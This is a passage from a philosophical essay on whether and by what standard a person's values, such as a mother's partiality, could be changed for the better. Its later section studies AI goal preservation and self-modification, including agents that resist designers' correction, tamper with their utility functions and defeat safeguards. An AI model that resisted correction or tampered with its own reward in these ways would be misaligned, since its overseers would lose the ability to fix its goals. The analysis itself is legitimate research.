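David Enoch tries to meet this demand in "The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism" (2010). He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured judgements that helped our ancestors survive, and if survival is good, many of those judgements, such as that one should feed a hungry child, will be true. Philosophers call this a third-factor account because a third factor, the goodness of survival, links selection to the moral truth. The agreement between our judgements and the truth is then no coincidence, even if selection never responded to moral facts.

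The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a value judgement in order to defend value judgements. Defenders of third-factor accounts reply that everyone does something similar elsewhere, since nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception. Kahane does not try to settle this dispute, but points out that if realists may start from the conviction that pain is bad, others may start from the conviction that parents should put their own children first. On that assumption, selection moved parents towards the truth by making them partial. A third-factor account can therefore defend the premise about suffering that de Lazari-Radek and Singer need only if the mother can defend her partiality in the same way.

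Other critics doubt the evolutionary history. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they recognise good reasons for them, an explanation that mentions only evolutionary, psychological and social causes will be incomplete, as it would be for mathematical beliefs formed competently. Street would answer that realists have the burden of showing that recognising such reasons influenced people's moral beliefs. Kahane is also wary of confident histories, because philosophers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already held.

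Showing that a value arose by chance instead of by selection would not defend it, because a disposition that spread through random genetic drift would be even more like the result of a coin toss. A better reason to doubt the evolutionary argument is that values differ a great deal between and within cultures, so a single evolutionary explanation is unlikely to cover them all. Kahane thinks that if we could estimate how much selection influenced each belief, we should lower our confidence in each by a corresponding amount. This would probably lower our confidence in partiality towards one's children a good deal, but it would do the same to the belief that pain is bad.

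In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) returns to the argument and finds that even altruism towards kin can be defended against it. Sidgwick thought it certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends equally on us. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. He accepts that a strong feeling is not enough to justify their view, but says the same is true of universal benevolence.

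The appeal to majority opinion is weaker than it seems. Parfit argued that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude undermines the support it gets from being universal, because everyone would have the attitude even if it were unjustified. Crisp's demand for equal treatment is harder to answer, since de Lazari-Radek and Singer also ultimately rely on a principle that seems evident to them.

Crisp has nevertheless become more sympathetic to their conclusion about egoism. He imagines visiting one planet whose rational inhabitants will sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants will sacrifice their own good for others. He now thinks the first group is more open to the charge of irrationality. But while he finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness, he allows that partiality towards relatives might outweigh that reason. The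 mother can therefore agree with him that she has a reason to help the stranger's child, and still put her daughter first.

These exchanges leave selective debunking weak. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their argument persuasive but not decisive, which seems generous given Kahane's objection about pain. A realist who learns why selection favoured parental partiality has some reason to be less sure that it is right, but that reason does not single out partiality for correction.

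### From doubting a judgement to replacing a desire

Even if the argument worked perfectly against partiality and nothing else, it would concern the mother's judgement that she owes her daughter more than she owes a stranger's child. The impartiality treatment would instead alter her love for her daughter.

Kahane distinguishes an attitude from the belief that the attitude is justified, and holds that debunking can undermine only the belief. Hauskeller concludes that if he wants to survive and must look after himself to do so, he can rationally put his own good first. Learning the evolutionary origin of his concern for himself gives him a reason to doubt that it is objectively right, but no reason to give it up. The mother could say the same about her love for her daughter.

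Street's account of how values evolved supports this separation. Animals cared for their young long before any of them could judge what parents owe their children. The judgement came later, and few mothers love their daughters because of it, so discrediting it need not weaken their love. Some desires do depend on a belief. For example, a man who wants revenge only because he thinks honour demands it may stop wanting it once he doubts that it does.

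A reformer needs another premise to get from "this judgement is unjustified" to "this desire should go", because facts about origins do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. She might propose that people should replace any desire they cannot independently show to be correct. That rule would threaten partiality, but also the desire for company, the wish to avoid pain and perhaps the desire to follow the rule itself.

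Alternatively, the reformer could claim that impartial love is better than partial love. This premise is more sensible, but debunking does not supply it, because losing grounds for a belief is different from gaining grounds for its opposite. Suppose the mother was 80 per cent confident that she owes her daughter more, 10 per cent confident that she owes both children the same, and 10 per cent confident that nobody owes anybody anything. If the argument lowers her confidence in the first view to 40 per cent, the 40 points it loses need not all go to the second. Some may go to the third, because selection also helps to explain why she thinks she owes help to anyone at all.

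The global argument is even less useful to a reformer. Dale and Saad distinguish debunking arguments that allow people to correct their values from those that do not. If selection has corrupted every value judgement and nobody can get from these judgements to better ones, then nobody can know that the impartiality treatment would be an improvement, because that judgement is as suspect as the one the treatment was supposed to correct.

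Doubt about a judgement can still change what a person does. When the mother insisted that the doctor see her daughter first, she may have believed that her daughter had a stronger claim to treatment than the sicker child. An evolutionary explanation could reasonably lead her to doubt that belief, and the next time she could let the sicker child go first without loving her daughter any less.

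## Choosing the standard by which new values count as better

The argument for redesign still needs a standard for judging whether new values are better, and that standard can't come from the new values. If the impartiality treatment works, the mother will probably be glad afterwards that she took it, but a treatment that made her care about nobody could leave her just as glad.

### The person's other values

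The most modest standard is the rest of what a person already values, because applying it requires no theory of value. A man who enjoys gossip but also values his friends' trust can see that gossiping makes them trust him less, which gives him a reason to want to enjoy it less.

Some people think reason cannot do more than this. Nesov and Davis, in *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, a short LessWrong reference entry, hold that decision theory helps people get what they want but doesn't specify what to want. In their view, rationality can correct someone only if her wants conflict or she has misunderstood them. The entry rules out only the claim that rationality by itself demands a change in values, so its title is not a ban on changing them.

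Consistency as a standard has two weaknesses. It doesn't determine which of two conflicting values should change, so the man could resolve the conflict by no longer caring about trust. It also doesn't rule out bad values that are consistent with each other. A miser who prizes solitude and thinks generosity is weakness has no conflict to resolve.

### Desires about desires

A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He describes a drug addict who craves the drug but hates the craving, and who feels when he gives in that some force other than his own will has moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict he calls a wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

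Frankfurt adds that a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and, to understand them better, would like to feel their craving but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore gives most importance to second-order desires about which desire should move a person to act.

According to *Valuing ice cream sandwiches*, the philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't value it, because he doesn't want to crave it. This suggests that a change is an improvement if it brings what people want closer to what they want to want. Removing either the addict's craving or his wish to be sober would end his inner conflict, but only removing the craving would count as an improvement.

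It is less clear why second-order desires deserve this authority. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that they are themselves only desires. Suppose a young man has grown up believing that homosexuality is shameful, and wants not to be attracted to men. Judged by his second-order desire, the attraction should go, but many people would say that the shame should go instead. He could ask whether he wants to have that second-order desire, but the same question arises about his answer. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one of his desires, but the young man might identify decisively with his desire not to be attracted to men.

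### What a person would value if she knew more

Lewis (2009) does not treat people's present attitudes as final either. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He says conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

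Views of this kind explain how people can be wrong about what is valuable even if value depends on their attitudes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has some sympathy for such views, gives the example of a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. The man knows giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, and if he pictured those lives more vividly, he would rather give it away. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a woman is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would drop it if she realised this.

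People change their minds for many reasons, and someone has to decide which of these changes count as learning. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist discovers that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the book would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. We can't say whether her ideal self has read the book without first deciding which of these judgments is right. The order in which she learns things may also matter, so two versions of her who read all the same books could end up with different values.

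Giving her all the facts would not remove the problem, and it would make her very strange. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, cannot explain why, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has found something precious or has stopped caring about what he cares about.

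Letting people choose how to idealise themselves is a poor standard, because they are often unsure how they ought to reflect, and some would choose never to hear an unwelcome fact. Letting their *ideal* selves choose is no better, because we would need to know how to idealise them before we could ask. It also isn't enough that the resulting person approves of the process, since brainwashing that turns someone into a zealot can also make him grateful for it.

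Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers whose verdicts don't settle the matter. That seems right to me, and their advice may still be useful where many different idealised selves agree. For example, he expects hardly any of his own idealised selves to want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks.

### The cruelty pill

On an attitude-dependent view, what is good depends on what people value, or would value on reflection. In a standard objection, everyone takes a pill that makes them approve of cruelty, and they would still approve after learning all the facts and thinking hard. The view then seems to imply that cruelty has become good. But its victims suffer as much as before, which suggests that its badness never depended on anyone's attitudes.

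Philippa Foot drew a distinction that helps to show what the objection adds. Michael Smith discusses it in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the symposium that includes Lewis's paper. If we tell a man that he should catch the noon train because he wants to go home, we withdraw the advice when he stops wanting to go. But we still say that a cruel man should not be cruel, even if he tells us truthfully that kindness would serve none of his desires. Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette also apply whatever a person wants. Someone who replies in the first person to a letter written in the third person has broken a rule, even if he doesn't care.

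Etiquette would change, however, if everybody's attitudes to it changed. The pill example is meant to show that morality seems not to depend even on what everybody thinks.

Some defenders of attitude-dependent views reply by fixing the standard to our *actual* attitudes, much as economists report wages in 1990 prices so that inflation doesn't make everyone look richer. On this proposal, calling something good means that we, as we are now, would approve of it on reflection. We would not approve of cruelty, so it is bad even in an imagined world where everyone has taken the pill and enjoys cruelty.

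Lewis thought this reply only made the worry harder to express. He wrote that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze while using the word "value" just as we do now. We would then have fixed the word to those attitudes and spoken truly when we called seasickness a value. Defenders of the reply therefore cannot claim that their attitudes are better placed than the pill-takers' to set the standard. The reply also causes trouble for the idea of moral progress. An ancient Athenian who approved of slavery could have fixed the standard to Athenian attitudes, and he would have been mistaken only if the Athenians would have rejected slavery on reflection.

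Simon Blackburn answers the objection differently. He holds that "cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval of cruelty and does not describe anyone's attitudes. Whether cruelty would be acceptable if everyone approved of it is a moral question, and we have to answer it with the moral outlook we have. Kicking a dog is wrong because of the dog's pain, which does not depend on public opinion. Anyone who thought it became permissible once enough people liked it would have a bad moral outlook. Blackburn can therefore say as firmly as any realist that cruelty would still be wrong.

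But the pill-takers can be just as firm, and Blackburn offers no standpoint outside both outlooks from which to judge between them. Andy Egan (2007) found a related difficulty. For Blackburn, to think "I might be wrong" is to think that I might change my mind if my outlook improved. So if one of my convictions would survive every improvement, I can't regard it as mistaken, although I can regard someone else's equally stable conviction as mistaken.

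Both replies correctly imply that a person deciding whether to swallow the pill should refuse, since under both she judges the change by the values she has beforehand. An agent that always judges this way will tend to keep its current values, including any it would be better off without.

Sharon Street ties a person's reasons to that person's own attitudes, which raises a problem even when nobody has redesigned those attitudes. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, has no conflicting values and makes no factual mistakes. In a 2009 paper, Street accepts that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people, though everyone else would have reason to stop him. She adds that the real Caligula was surely nothing like this, because human beings have many other concerns that pull against cruelty. Someone without those concerns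 would be so alien that our intuitions about him may be unreliable.

Street gives up the claim that Caligula is making a mistake, which many people find unacceptable. A treatment that made him compassionate would be a disaster by his own standard. His victims would have excellent reasons to want him to take it, but they could not show him that he was missing anything.

### Truths that do not depend on attitudes

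A value realist can say that Caligula is wrong about suffering in the same way that someone can be wrong about the distance to the moon. On this view, new values are better if they are closer to the truth. This explains why everyone could be mistaken at once and why the cruelty pill would make people worse. The main difficulty is finding out what the truth is, since, as Street's dilemma suggests, selection may have had too much influence on the values people would use to look for it. If nobody can find out which values are closer to the truth, the standard is not much help to someone considering a treatment.

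Realism is also less plausible for some values. Thomas Nagel remarked that one would have to be "dotty" to think that certain very personal values come from the things valued rather than from the person who values them. The philosopher Kirwin suggests that this seems absurd because people can acceptably value different things in some parts of life, such as when one person likes vanilla and another doesn't.

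The mother's love for her daughter is hard to classify. The girl is no more important than other children, yet few people would conclude that her mother is mistaken. A realist could say that all parents have a reason to put their own children first, and that this is as objective as any other truth about value. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would deny this. If realism is true, at most one side is right, but the mother can't work out which from realism alone.

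### Solving problems without a final goal

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks values can improve without approaching any ideal. In his abstract for a lecture at Temple University, he distinguishes teleological progress, which means getting closer to a goal, from pragmatic progress, which means solving some of the problems of one's current situation. He was writing about science, but medicine may be the easiest illustration of pragmatic progress. Doctors could tell that learning to treat infections was progress without knowing what perfect health would be.

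Kitcher applies this to ethics in *Moral Progress* (2021). His examples are the abolition of chattel slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. The publisher's description summarises his view as "progress from rather than progress to". He is particularly interested in exclusion, where nobody listens to people's complaints about how others treat them, and in false consciousness, where people have come to accept their own mistreatment. He has also argued that realism fails to account for moral progress. Rottschaefer (2012), who is generally sympathetic to Kitcher's project, examines that claim.

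The main attraction of judging new values by the problems they solve is that people can agree slavery was a terrible problem while disagreeing about what an ideal society would be like. But somebody has to decide what counts as a problem. A slave owner could have said that the problem was slaves running away, and that harsher laws would solve it. Kitcher would answer that people should identify problems through a well-informed conversation among everyone affected, in which they take one another's interests seriously. That is a good answer, but it assumes that everyone affected should be included, which the slave owner rejected.

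In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher proposed that ethics began as a way to deal with failures of altruism that caused conflict within small groups. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the idea worth pursuing but notes that it leaves open whether fulfilling this function is good, a question Kitcher himself acknowledges. The same question arises about biological functions.

Excluded people have often had to force others to recognise a problem before there could be much of a conversation about it. *Philip Kitcher. Moral Progress* (2022), a review of Kitcher's book, opens with the line "They didn't give us the vote. We took it," from a documentary about women's suffrage.

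### Hanson and Callard on replacing values

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard disagree about whether people can test their values in the way these standards suggest. Hanson opens *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, by complaining that people hastily pick up beliefs and values from parents and films without considering the alternatives. He concludes that all these beliefs and values should be open to doubt. People already test beliefs against evidence and against other beliefs, and Hanson thinks they could test values too, for instance by looking for inconsistency across their choices.

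Callard asks whether Hanson values consistency. If he does, he is judging his other values by one he isn't questioning. She loves buying dresses but also wants room to move in her bedroom, and noticing the clash doesn't tell her which to give up. Hanson replies that buying dresses is more a strategy than a value, and that nobody can question one belief without relying on others either. He is happy to hold some values fixed while he examines the rest.

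Callard's deeper objection is that to doubt something is to ask whether it is true. She describes valuing as a bundle of dispositions to believe that a thing is valuable, to want it and to have feelings about it. She believes that square dancing is valuable but has no interest in doing it, so she doesn't value it. Of these three dispositions, only the belief could be true or false. Hanson suggests that doubting a desire might mean having another desire about it. Callard answers that she likes to stay up late and wishes she didn't want to, but sees nothing doubtful about that desire.

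Hanson offers to stop using the word "doubt". He is asking whether to keep a value or swap it for another, and people can answer by whatever standards they have. Callard thinks the word matters because it makes changing one's values sound like throwing out bad beliefs. In her view, people change their values mainly by coming to appreciate something more fully, after which other things fade into the background. Hanson sees only a change of weights, which you could describe as either adding to one value or subtracting from another.

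They also disagree about what it means to change *your own* values. Hanson says that if you know films affect your values and you choose to watch them, you are changing your values. Callard points out that dying would also eliminate all your values, but nobody would call suicide a way of revising your outlook. She also distinguishes taking a pill to acquire a belief from investigating whether the belief is true. Similarly, she says, you change a value by trying to make it represent more accurately what is valuable. Hanson doesn't object to other methods if they work, such as working out where a value leads and pulling back if the consequences are horrible. Callard thinks his methods produce only shallow changes, because a person who makes her values consistent will still protect whatever matters most to her.

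Hanson's and Callard's own histories don't settle the argument. Hanson used to want the usual marks of status. He came to care less about them, partly because he saw how little the high-status people he met got for their efforts, and partly because he found other kinds of success more attractive. Callard interprets this change differently. She thinks he discovered that insight is important and then wanted status only for things that deserve it. She herself collected books until she realised that she cared about the ideas in them. Hanson also became less libertarian after learning about cultural evolution. He had always assumed that his political values would help a culture survive, so he had never had to rank them against survival.

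Near the end of their discussion, Callard and Hanson consider older people who treasure a way of life that younger people care little about. Callard thinks the young could come to appreciate it more, but that an appeal to consistency could persuade them only if their indifference contradicted something else they valued. Hanson says he would rather collect many tools for reconsidering values than rely on one, and the discussion ends without the two agreeing.

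I think Hanson is right that we should revise our values a few at a time, judging each change by the values we hold fixed, and Callard doesn't really deny this. But the choice of which values to hold fixed largely determines which changes we accept. Callard's alternative avoids this problem only if there is something valuable for the person to discover.

### Aspiration

Callard calls her preferred kind of change aspiration. In *Aspiration*, an earlier episode of Minds Almost Meeting, she defines it as the process of rationally acquiring a new final value over time. She distinguishes this from self-cultivation, in which a person only serves a value she already has, such as by learning to enjoy exercise in order to be healthier. Ambition also differs from aspiration, because an ambitious person already appreciates what she is pursuing, even if getting it takes decades.

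How can someone have a reason to pursue a value she doesn't yet appreciate? In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard discusses a student who takes a class to learn to love classical music. The student can't yet act from that love. She vaguely senses something good in the music, and she may need the promise of a good grade or some chocolate to sit through a symphony. She also knows that these reasons are inadequate and hopes to replace them with better ones. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate the reasons the student will have once she can hear what is good about the music.

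Hanson suspects that such people only learn facts about themselves. If he tries mushrooms and likes them, perhaps he was always the sort of person who would. Callard replies that someone who learns geometry always had the potential to understand it, but still had to learn it. She concedes that tasting a mushroom takes much less effort than learning to love an art.

Aspiration explains how a person's values can change deeply without anyone adjusting her like a machine, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is for the better. Callard warns that people sometimes try so hard to love someone, or to see the point of a field of study, that they waste years on something that isn't there. A recruit to a cruel gang could also begin with a vague attraction to its way of life and gradually learn to appreciate it. Callard needs one of the other standards, most naturally the realist's, to explain why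 the recruit has become corrupt while the music student has learned something.

### How the verdict on the treatment changes

Suppose the mother values both fairness and her devotion to her daughter. She wishes she cared more about other people's children but has never wished she loved her daughter less. The impartiality treatment could make her concern equal in two ways, and the standards lead to different verdicts on them.

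| Standard | Concern for strangers rises | Love for her daughter falls |
|---|---|---|
| Her other present values | Better only if fairness matters more to her than devotion | Worse, since nobody gains and she loses her devotion |
| Her second-order desires | Better in part: she wants to care more, but perhaps not equally | Worse |
| What she would value on reflection | Depends on how she reflects | Probably worse |
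| Attitude-independent truth | Better if everyone's good matters equally to what she should do; perhaps worse if parents have special reasons | Worse on either view |
| Solving present problems | Better if her favouritism harms others and milder remedies fail | Worse, since it creates a problem for her daughter |

The verdicts on lowering her love for her daughter agree because she would end up caring less about one child and no more about any other. Raising her concern for strangers is harder to judge because she has limited time and money. If she loved two sick strangers as much as she now loves her daughter, she might leave her daughter's bedside to help them. A utilitarian would see this as an improvement if she did more good by leaving, but someone who thinks children have a special claim on their parents would not.

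Reflection could lead the mother to favor equal concern or to reject it. If she spent a month with the families on the ward, she might come to want equal concern for every child there. If she spent the month imagining her daughter's life with a mother who was no more attached to her than to anyone else, she might decide against it. Both experiences would make her better informed, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

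Hanson could regard the treatment as another tool, which the mother would judge by whichever values she holds fixed. For Callard, taking it would be more like swallowing a pill to acquire a belief. A mother who instead aspired to care about other people's children would start with one child, perhaps by visiting the one who had to wait, and she could stop if she found herself neglecting her own children.

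## Deciding when the choice changes the decider's own preferences

Whichever standard the mother adopts, she has to apply it before the treatment, but she would live with the result after the treatment had changed her values. Under ordinary decision theory, people should choose whatever they value most, given their beliefs. The theory has no special rule for choices that would change what they value. She could decide by the values she has now, by the ones she would have afterwards, or by a mixture of the two.

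### Why an agent would keep its goals

In a well-known example of Yudkowsky's, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, and he can see that he would kill people if he took it. He might be delighted with his new values afterward, but he judges the pill by what he cares about now.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the point in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still works towards it, so almost any agent has a reason to protect its goals, whatever they are. Bostrom gives much the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). The result is goal preservation, in which an agent that judges by its present utility function tends to keep that function unchanged. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) illustrate this in *An AGI Modifying Its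 Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* with an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is considering a switch to thumbtacks. The machine would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, so it would probably keep its old goal.

### Three artificial agents

Omohundro's argument is informal and rests on two unstated assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made these explicit with a mathematical model. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also picks any utility function to use at the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do, since an agent that leaves its goals alone with that much freedom would also leave them alone with less. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the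 agent maximises the total over all future steps, with later steps counting for less.

Their example is a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It earns rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the machine can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

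A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Once it has typed the command, every moment scores 1, the maximum, so no other plan can do better. Everitt and colleagues prove this for every hedonistic agent. After the change, the machine's utility no longer depends on chess. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and to stop anyone from restoring its old utility function.

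An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts its own behaviour as if it would keep choosing moves as it does now. It therefore expects to play equally good chess whether or not it types the command, so it is indifferent to typing it and could ruin itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts that its altered self would choose differently. A machine that gets the maximum score for any move has no reason to play well, so it would win fewer games. That is a loss by the present function, so the agent does not use the command.

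Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose that each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so an average score of 0.6 per move has a total value of 6. Let 0.6 be what the machine earns while it cares about chess, and 0.1 what it would earn, by its original function, if it stopped caring. Counting from the first move after the decision, the agents would value their options like this:

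| Agent | Keep the old function | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has so far acted optimally by its original function and is considering a successor that would act worse by that function in some situation that might arise. The model gives every situation some probability, so adopting the successor would lower the expected value of the future, as measured by the original function. An agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to calculate faster.

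Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that under some usual assumptions agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, he proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the function unchanged. That is also true of ignorant agents, and an agent that is indifferent between two policies may pick the harmful one. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

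None of this shows that keeping one's goals is good. Everitt and colleagues admit that their realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they define the agent as maximising its original utility function and measure its performance by that same function. They also note that if the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it, and that if they meant it to go on learning what to value, it may prefer to stop learning and keep its current values. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which people considering a change in their own values seldom know.

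### The machine that does nothing

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, comes to the opposite conclusion. He imagines a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and gets more utility the fewer moves it needs. When he lets the program change its utility function, it sets the function to a constant, infinity. No solution could then score higher, so the program stops working on the puzzle. Menezes thinks any sufficiently intelligent machine that people design will end up like this, because a far superior intelligence could defeat any safeguard a human designer built. He thinks only minds under evolutionary pressure would keep going, since those that did nothing would die out.

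The infinite score, however, comes from the new function. The old function scores an unsolved puzzle lower than a solved one, so a program that used it to evaluate the alteration would rate the alteration as a way of failing. Menezes describes a hedonistic agent and assumes that every agent is like it. His point about safeguards depends on the same assumption, because a machine that evaluates changes by its present function has no reason to defeat them. He also treats utility itself as the machine's goal.

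Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a machine has an internal counter that measures its progress and discovers that it can raise the counter directly. They say that if the machine does this, its designers were mistaken about its goal, which was always a high number in the counter, and the useful work was only a means of getting one.

### When a change serves the goals one has

An agent that judges by its present goals may still have reasons to change them, and Omohundro gave three. The agent may want its utility function to take a certain form, or storing the function may use a lot of resources. The third reason matters more for people: other agents may treat the agent better if its goals are different. A person who would want revenge whatever the harm to herself is less likely to be attacked, provided her enemies know this.

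Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants Alice to be nice to it and offers her a reward if she is. Once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by paying her. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't believe the offer and is mean. If the machine gives itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, and Alice can see that it has, she will be nice and collect her reward. Even after paying, the machine is better off by its *old* utility function. This works only if the machine cares how others act towards it and they can observe at least part of what it values. But an agent that can rewrite itself also has less to fear from a bad reputation, because it can make itself honest again after cheating someone. Others therefore have less reason to trust its good reputation.

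The mother could be in the machine's position. Suppose a hospital would hire her and treat her daughter for free, but only if she became impartial enough to decide which child a doctor sees first. She might agree to the change for her daughter's sake. She would have to weigh the free care against what the girl would lose at home, but she could do so using only the values she already has.

People also pursue things harder when they want them for their own sake. A doctor who wants to cure her patients might read more research if she came to enjoy it. The risk is that she will still enjoy reading when it no longer helps her patients, and will read when she should be treating them.

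Lastly, an agent may want to be different, as people do when they have second-order desires. Miller and colleagues count this as an exception to the usual rule, and distinguish it from cases where an agent only learns a fact that its existing values already take into account. An agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false will act differently after seeing a proof, but it has no need to change its utility function. Similarly, a mother who already wants the sicker child to go first does not change her values when she learns that the sicker child is not hers.

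### The treatment in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusing the treatment is worth 10 to the mother. If she refuses, her values stay the same, so refusing is still worth 10 to her later. Accepting is worth 4 by her present values, because other children would gain but her daughter would get less of her attention. Accepting is worth 12 by the values she would have after the treatment.

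If she judges by her present values, as a realistic agent would, she compares 10 with 4 and refuses. But suppose she also wants to be an impartial person, and becoming one is worth 7 to her now. The 7 must be for the change itself, because the 4 already includes the benefit to other children. Accepting then scores 4 + 7 = 11, so she accepts, still judging only by her present values. Goal preservation is a tendency to protect whatever a person now cares about, which can include becoming different.

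Now leave out the 7, and let her future self have a say. Call the weight of that later self *w*, a number between 0 and 1, and give her present self the rest. Accepting is worth

4(1 − *w*) + 12*w* = 4 + 8*w*,

and refusing is still worth 10, because both selves give it that score. Accepting wins when 4 + 8*w* is greater than 10, that is, when *w* is above 0.75. The mother would have to give her later self more than three times the weight of her present one.

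With *w* at 0, she decides roughly as a realistic artificial agent does, and with *w* at 1, roughly as a hedonistic one does.

### Pettigrew's changing selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) defends a rule of this kind. His example is whether to adopt a child, a decision he had been struggling with for over a decade. A child would take time away from his friends, which he would dislike. But he has watched some friends become parents and come to value time with their children more than time with him, and the same might happen to him if he adopted.

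Pettigrew proposes to treat a person's selves at different times somewhat like the members of a group. Each self has a utility function, and the person should decide using a weighted average of these functions. Only the selves who would exist in an outcome help to determine its value. The impartial mother would probably disapprove of refusing the treatment, but her opinion of refusing doesn't count, because she will never exist if the mother's present self refuses.

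Pettigrew averages only values, not beliefs. When somebody makes a decision for a group, the others can complain if she relies only on her own values, but not if she relies on her own well-informed beliefs about the facts, because they all want true beliefs. He thinks a future self has the same kind of complaint.

One of his characters, Aneri, must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She now values conservation at 5 and police work at 3, because police work demands more conformity than she would like. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, and after some time as a police officer she would value the job at 10. Working in conservation would not change her values, so she would still value it at 5. If she gives no weight to her past selves, police work is worth 3 + 7*w*, which is more than 5 when *w* is above 2/7. Joining the police therefore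 requires giving much less weight to future values than accepting the treatment does in the mother's case.

Pettigrew reaches this rule after rejecting several others. One of them holds that a person's basic values never change, only the things that satisfy them. It works well for small matters. If he likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, and a friend is bringing him ice cream on Friday, he should ask for chocolate, because he always values the pleasure of eating it. His brother, who loathed broccoli, once made the comically absurd argument that he had no reason to want to like it, since he would then end up eating it, and he hates it.

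It is harder to name something that Aneri values equally before and after joining the police, except getting what she wants at the time. Pettigrew has two objections to making that the aim. His first uses the example of a novelist who longs to have finished a book for as long as she is writing it, and who will stop caring about it the day she finishes. She never has what she wants at the time, yet it seems quite rational for her to write the novel. His second objection is that this aim makes it too easy to choose new preferences. Someone who would give up any value for one that is easier to satisfy hardly seems to value anything, but this aim would require Aneri to join the police however much her values changed, as long as the new ones were slightly better satisfied.

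Another proposal is to let second-order desires decide. Pettigrew replies that they often change along with the desires they are about. A man who doesn't want children may be glad that he doesn't want them, but if he became a father, he might come to want them and be just as glad of that.

On a third view, a change in someone's values is really a change in her beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew illustrates it with Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is objectively worth 9 and that it is worth 1, so for now she values it at 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent sure of one answer or the other. Her valuation will then be either

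(0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 1) = 8.2 or (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.8.

She considers these equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present valuation already accounts for her future opinions, so she has no conflict to settle.

This works only if she treats the change as learning. Pettigrew points out that someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be convinced he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. A person can likewise foresee how her values will change without thinking that they will become more accurate. Pettigrew also finds it implausible that one utility function is correct for everyone. A value realist will be less troubled by that, but she still has to distinguish changes that come from insight from those that, like the drug's effects, do not.

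Averaging has its own difficulties, and one of them shows up in a quarrel about a film. Maura and Noni have heard that a film called *Washington* is on. If it is about the president, Maura would give it 3 and Noni −5. If it is a political drama set in the city, their scores are the other way round. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the film she would like, so each expects

(0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × −5) = 1

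from going, which beats the 0 they would get from staying at home. But whichever film it is, the average of their scores is (3 − 5)/2 = −1. The pair should go if they average their expectations, and stay at home if they average their values for each possible film. Pettigrew concedes that his rule has the same problem with a person's selves, so that its advice can depend on how finely she describes the outcomes. He believes that he can deal with it.

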